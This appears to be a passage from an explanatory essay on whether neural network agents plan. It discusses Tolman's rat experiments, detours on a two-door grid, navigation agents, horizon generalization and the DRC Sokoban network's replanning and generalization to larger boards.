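The shortcut test came later, in *Studies in Spatial Learning* (1946), by Tolman, Benbow Ritchie and Donald Kalish. They trained rats to reach food by a roundabout path, then blocked it and opened 18 new paths that fanned out from the starting area. The most popular path, which 36% of the rats chose, led almost straight to where the food had been. A sense of the food's direction can explain this choice, but a memorized chain of turns cannot, because it included none of the new paths. A lamp near the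 food may have helped the rats find that direction. An agent that always heads towards its goal would pass this test but could still get stuck behind a wall in a detour test.

The two-door grid shows how an agent that relies on stored action values fails at a detour. With both doors open, the stored value of moving down from a2 is −3, and that of going back to S is −5. At S, the value of left is −4 and that of right is −6. The left door then closes while the agent is at a2. Suppose that after each move, the agent replaces that move's stored value with the reward it received plus the best stored value in the square where it ended up. For simplicity, suppose also that it never tries moves that were already blocked in training.

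The first push against the closed door lowers the value of moving down to −1 − 3 = −4, and the second lowers it to −1 − 4 = −5. Going back now looks equally good, so the agent may return to S. But the stored values there are still −4 for left and −6 for right, so it walks to the closed door again. Only this second trip lowers the value of left at S, to −6, although the true value is now −8.

An agent with a model has to correct only one fact, that b2 is now a wall. Its next search rejects every route through b2. Stored values summarize how good the routes were without recording which squares they used, so a failure at the door does not immediately change the value at S.

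This weakness applies to agents that store a value for each place. A network that receives the whole layout as input can compute new values as soon as the wall appears. So it matters whether an agent can see a block from a distance or has to run into it, as Tolman's rats did.

### Agents that navigate

Banino, Barry and colleagues gave an artificial agent a version of the shortcut test in *Vector-based Navigation Using Grid-like Representations in Artificial Agents* (2018). They first trained a recurrent network, with the correct answers supplied, to track its position from its speed and turns. Some of its units became active in regular hexagonal patterns, like the grid cells in mammals' brains. An agent that received this network's output then learned from reward to reach goals. When the researchers opened passages that had been closed throughout training, the agent took the shorter routes,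 while comparison agents without the grid-like units did much worse.

The agent had evidently not just memorized its turns. But as the title suggests, it could have relied on a vector giving the direction and distance to the goal, which is enough to choose between open doors. It also did not learn this skill from reward alone, because separate supervised training had taught the network to keep track of position.

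Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) gave their agents much less help in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*. The agents sensed only their own movement and had to reach a point at a given distance and direction. They used ordinary fully connected and recurrent networks, with nothing in the design that favored maps, and were trained by reinforcement learning. In new environments, they reached the goal about 95% of the time.

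An agent can achieve much of this by heading for the goal and following any wall it bumps into, and the blind agents did follow walls. But they also used information from about 1,000 earlier steps and took shortcuts. In one experiment, the researchers gave a second agent the memory that the first agent had built up on its way to the goal. The second agent made the same journey without many of the first agent's detours. The researchers could also decode maps of the surroundings from the agents' memories, though these maps were selective and depended on the task.

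The blind agents built their maps as they moved, without any change to their weights. A trained policy can therefore learn a new place during a single episode and use that knowledge to find a better route. Closing a passage after the agent had mapped it would be a harder test, because the agent's memory would then be wrong.

An agent can also navigate well but go to the wrong place. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied a network trained to move a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top right part of the maze. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner, depending on the maze.

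Researchers found that 11 channels in the maze-solving network tracked the cheese's position. By editing these channels, they could partly control where the mouse went, including to places with no cheese. The network could find routes through new mazes to several destinations, but its training had not settled which destination to prefer. Adding search would not by itself correct this, because a search using the same mixed goals would find good routes to the same wrong places.

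None of these experiments changed the rules of movement. Such a change would probably be hard for the DRC, because its weights encode that a pushed box moves one square. If boxes slid until they hit something, its planned paths would be wrong. A tree search with hand-written rules would need only a new rule for pushes, while MuZero would have to learn the change from new games.

### Long routes from short ones

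Some agents improve when a separate planner gives them waypoints, because a nearby waypoint is easier to reach than a distant goal. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, ask when a policy would gain nothing from this help. They consider a policy π(a | s, g) that receives both the current state s and a goal g. The policy is *invariant to planning* if it chooses the same action for the final goal as for the planner's waypoint w:

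π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w).

On the original two-door grid, the best first move from S is left whether the target is G or the left door on the way to it, so a policy can go left in both cases without using the door as a waypoint.

Myers and colleagues show that a policy can have this property if it always picks the action that leaves the shortest remaining distance, according to a distance function d that obeys the triangle inequality:

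d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g).

A route through a waypoint can never be shorter than the shortest distance to the goal. The distance from s to g may differ from the distance back, as it must in a game where some moves are irreversible. The planner picks the waypoint with the smallest total distance from s to the waypoint and from there to g. Such a waypoint lies on a shortest route, so a best move towards it is also a best move towards the goal.

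This leads to what they call *horizon generalization*. Suppose the policy acts optimally for every pair of states less than a distance c apart. For a goal up to 2c away, there is a waypoint within that range, and the policy takes the same action for the goal as for the waypoint. It therefore acts optimally up to 2c, and by the same argument up to 4c, 8c and so on. If c is 4, four doublings extend the range to 64.

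The proof assumes that the policy is already optimal for short distances everywhere in the environment. It applies to pairs of states further apart than any pair in training, but not to states that training did not include. A real network only approximates the distances, and errors that hardly matter over four steps could matter over 64. In experiments by Myers and colleagues, methods based on such distances did generalize from short to long routes in complex environments.

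Longer routes therefore do not always require search at decision time. A closed door is a different problem because it changes the distances. If the policy learned that G is four moves from S and does not receive the layout as input, it will still go left after the left door closes.

### Walls that come and go

The DRC receives the layout at every tick, and its training levels had different walls, but the walls stayed fixed during each level. In five handmade levels, Bush and colleagues added a wall after the agent's first step, blocking the route it had planned for a box. In all five, the arrows they decoded from the agent's memory changed over the next few steps to show another route to the same target. In one level, the agent had planned to push a box straight down, and after the change it planned to push the box right, down, left and then up.

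Bush and colleagues also tried the reverse, removing a wall to open a shorter route. The plan changed in only three of the five levels, and the agent kept its longer route in the other two. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching for alternatives.

The timing gives this idea slight support. In the three levels where the plan changed, the wall disappeared after the first step in two and after the second in the other. In the two levels where the plan did not change, the wall disappeared after the second and third steps, when the old route had had more time to form. The idea also fits the mechanism that Taufeeque and colleagues found in a similar DRC, where the strongest path suppresses its rivals. A new opening, unlike a new wall, would not weaken the current path.

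Not every network that spreads information locally would have this problem. In the spreading network on the two-door grid, suppose the left door is closed and the numbers have settled, so that S holds 6. If the door then opens, b2 takes the value 2 in the first round and a2 takes 3 in the second, which gives the agent at S enough information to choose left. When the door closes again, the low numbers beside it take three rounds to rise enough for the agent to turn the other way. The rule doesn't represent a route as finished, so it responds to openings as well as to blocks.

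Ten handmade examples are not enough to estimate how often the DRC replans successfully. They show its decoded plans, not its solve rate, and the agent could see each change immediately. Still, an agent that only replayed a stored sequence of pushes would not have produced new routes around the added walls.

### More boxes and larger boards

The DRC did only slightly worse on levels with extra boxes, seven in total. These levels had more conflicts between boxes, but the board was no larger, so most routes were probably about as long as before.

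The DRC's convolutional layers work on a board of any size, but the fully connected layers that choose its action accept only a 10×10 grid. To make the network work on larger boards, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced these output layers in 2024 with probes that read the next action from the last convolutional layer at every square. A simple formula combined the readings into one action. The replacement had 135 parameters, compared with about 800,000 in the original, and the researchers did not retrain the rest of the network.

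They tested the modified network on collections of levels by human designers, with up to 1,000 steps per level.

| Size of level | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No side above 10 | 221 of 486 | 45% |
| One side above 10 | 38 of 203 | 19% |
| Both sides above 10 | 64 of 484 | 13% |

The network also failed more than half of the levels that fit its original board, so size alone does not explain the low scores. The human designers' levels differ from the training levels in style and often in the number of boxes. The new output matched the original layers on only 77.9% of actions on medium Boxoban levels, so some failures may come from the new output turning a good plan into the wrong actions.

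Most of the successes on large boards came from three collections of easier levels. In one, *Sokoban Jr. 1*, the network solved 14 of the 19 large levels, including one of 18×21 squares, almost four times the area of a training board. It solved none of the 48 large levels in the collection named *Sokoban*. Two to four thinking steps helped a little in most collections. Going beyond four rarely helped, but one large level required 128.

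The network can therefore find some routes on boards much larger than any it trained on, without further training or an added search. But it does so unreliably, and giving it more time usually does not help much.

### How far information travels

A long route takes longer to compute in a network whose connections are local. The nine layer updates that DRC(3,3) performs per action can carry local information at most nine squares. If the network builds a path one square at a time, a route of L squares needs the computation of at least L/9 actions when the path grows from one end, and L/18 when it grows from both, rounded up. For a 60-square route this gives

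60 / 9 ≈ 6.7, so seven actions from one end,

30 / 9 ≈ 3.3, so four actions from both ends.

These are minimum times. In Bush and colleagues' blocked-corridor levels, the agent needed about one more thinking step for every four extra squares, which is less than half the maximum speed. At that rate, 60 squares would take 15 steps.

In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues reported that paths on a 20×20 level grew 7 to 10 squares from each end within the first "four steps". But the picture they cite shows the network after four ticks, at the first tick of its second step. If they meant ticks, information could have traveled at most 12 squares, so the paths grew nearly as fast as the architecture allows. If they meant full steps, the limit was 36 squares and growth was slow.

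The agent can move while it plans. It moves at most one square per action while information moves up to nine, so it can often finish a long plan on the way. In a plain maze, a wrong first step adds only a few extra moves, but a Sokoban agent may need to plan most of the route before its first push.

The estimate also depends on the method. Some supervised maze networks fill dead ends, which takes as many rounds as the longest dead end has squares, regardless of the route's length. A transformer can connect distant squares directly, so it could in principle join short segments into longer ones and double their length in each layer. Six doublings would cover 64 squares. The proof by Myers and colleagues uses the same kind of doubling.

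The DRC also has one long-distance connection, which gives every square pooled means and maximums at each tick. On a 10×10 board, pooling reduces a layer's 3,200 numbers to 64 and loses the location of each activation. The network could preserve rough locations by learning channels that respond only in certain regions, but it would still have to use the convolutions to build a detailed route.

Pooling also changes with the size of the board. One active square contributes 1/100 of its activation to the mean on a 10×10 board but only 1/1,600 on a 40×40 board, while the maximum does not shrink. When Guez and colleagues removed pooling, the network learned much more slowly at first but eventually performed just as well on boards of the usual size.

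### When the signal fades

More thinking time is not always enough for the DRC to solve a long level. Taufeeque and colleagues tested it on zig-zag levels, in which the agent has to push boxes through a series of parallel lanes to targets on the far side. The pattern is simple and can be made any size. The network solved every size up to 15×15 and failed at every larger size, however many thinking steps it received. On the larger boards, it pushed boxes through some of the lanes but never found the whole route.

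Taufeeque and colleagues found the explanation in the path channels, which store the planned moves. On a 40×40 level, the activations weakened as a path lengthened, and the path ended after 10 to 15 squares. The kernels had learned to copy activations only strongly enough for the distances on a training board, so more ticks cannot extend a path once its signal has faded.

The researchers therefore multiplied the weights of the kernels that update the hidden state by 1.2. The network then solved zig-zags up to 25×25. It also solved a 40×40 version of a level with a misleading branch, which it had previously solved only at 20×20. (The main text of the paper gives the factor as 1.4, but the appendix describing the experiment gives 1.2 as the factor that worked.) At 1.4, the plan on the 40×40 level got stuck in a loop, and activations elsewhere on the board changed chaotically.

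A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why a small change can have a large effect. Suppose an activation keeps 80% of its strength each time it is copied to the next square. After 15 squares, 0.8^15, or about 3.5%, is left. Multiplying by 1.2 raises the share kept to 96%, which leaves 54% after 15 squares and 20% after 40. Multiplying by 1.4 raises it to 112%, so activations grow as they spread, including those on wrong paths that the network needs to weaken. The real network limits how large activations can become, but it has a similar tradeoff between preserving activations on good paths and letting those on bad paths fade.

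The network's weights already contained a way of extending paths that worked at greater lengths, but training on small boards had not required the signal to last. The repair strengthened the kernels without teaching the network a new method or adding a search. Even then, the signal fades again on much larger levels.

### What Sokoban's worst cases imply

Joseph Culberson's proof that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete implies a different kind of limit for levels of unlimited size. It applies to any series of networks, one for each board size, that all have the same number of layers and limited numerical precision. Their width must grow at most polynomially with the board, and one simple procedure must generate them all. Such networks can solve only problems that need working memory proportional to at most the logarithm of the input's size, and PSPACE-complete problems provably need more. Therefore,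 no such series can decide correctly, for every Sokoban level, whether it has a solution.

A recurrent network escapes this limit because it can run for longer on larger boards. But if its running time grows only polynomially, it will still fail on some levels unless every PSPACE problem has a fast solution, which most researchers doubt. The same is true of explicit search, because knowing the exact rules does not make the hardest levels easy, and some levels take exponentially many moves to solve. But search can continue for as long as a level requires, if it has enough time and memory, while a fixed-depth network does the same amount of computation on every level.

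None of this makes small boards hard. With four boxes and an agent on 64 squares, a level has at most

635,376 × 60 ≈ 38 million

positions, where 635,376 is the number of ways to place the boxes and 60 is the number of squares left for the agent. A computer can check all of them. The A* program that Taufeeque and colleagues used found the best solution to a Boxoban level in anything from a few seconds to 15 minutes on one processor. There are also only finitely many 8×8 levels, so a large enough fixed-depth network could in principle solve every one that has a solution. The proof does not say how large that network would have to be or whether training would find it.

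Long routes are hard for a network with local connections because each layer passes information only a short distance. A network with nine 3×3 layers, no memory and no long-distance connections cannot find a 60-square route in one pass, because information from the goal never reaches the start. This is true even though finding a path across a grid without boxes is easy for a computer at any size.
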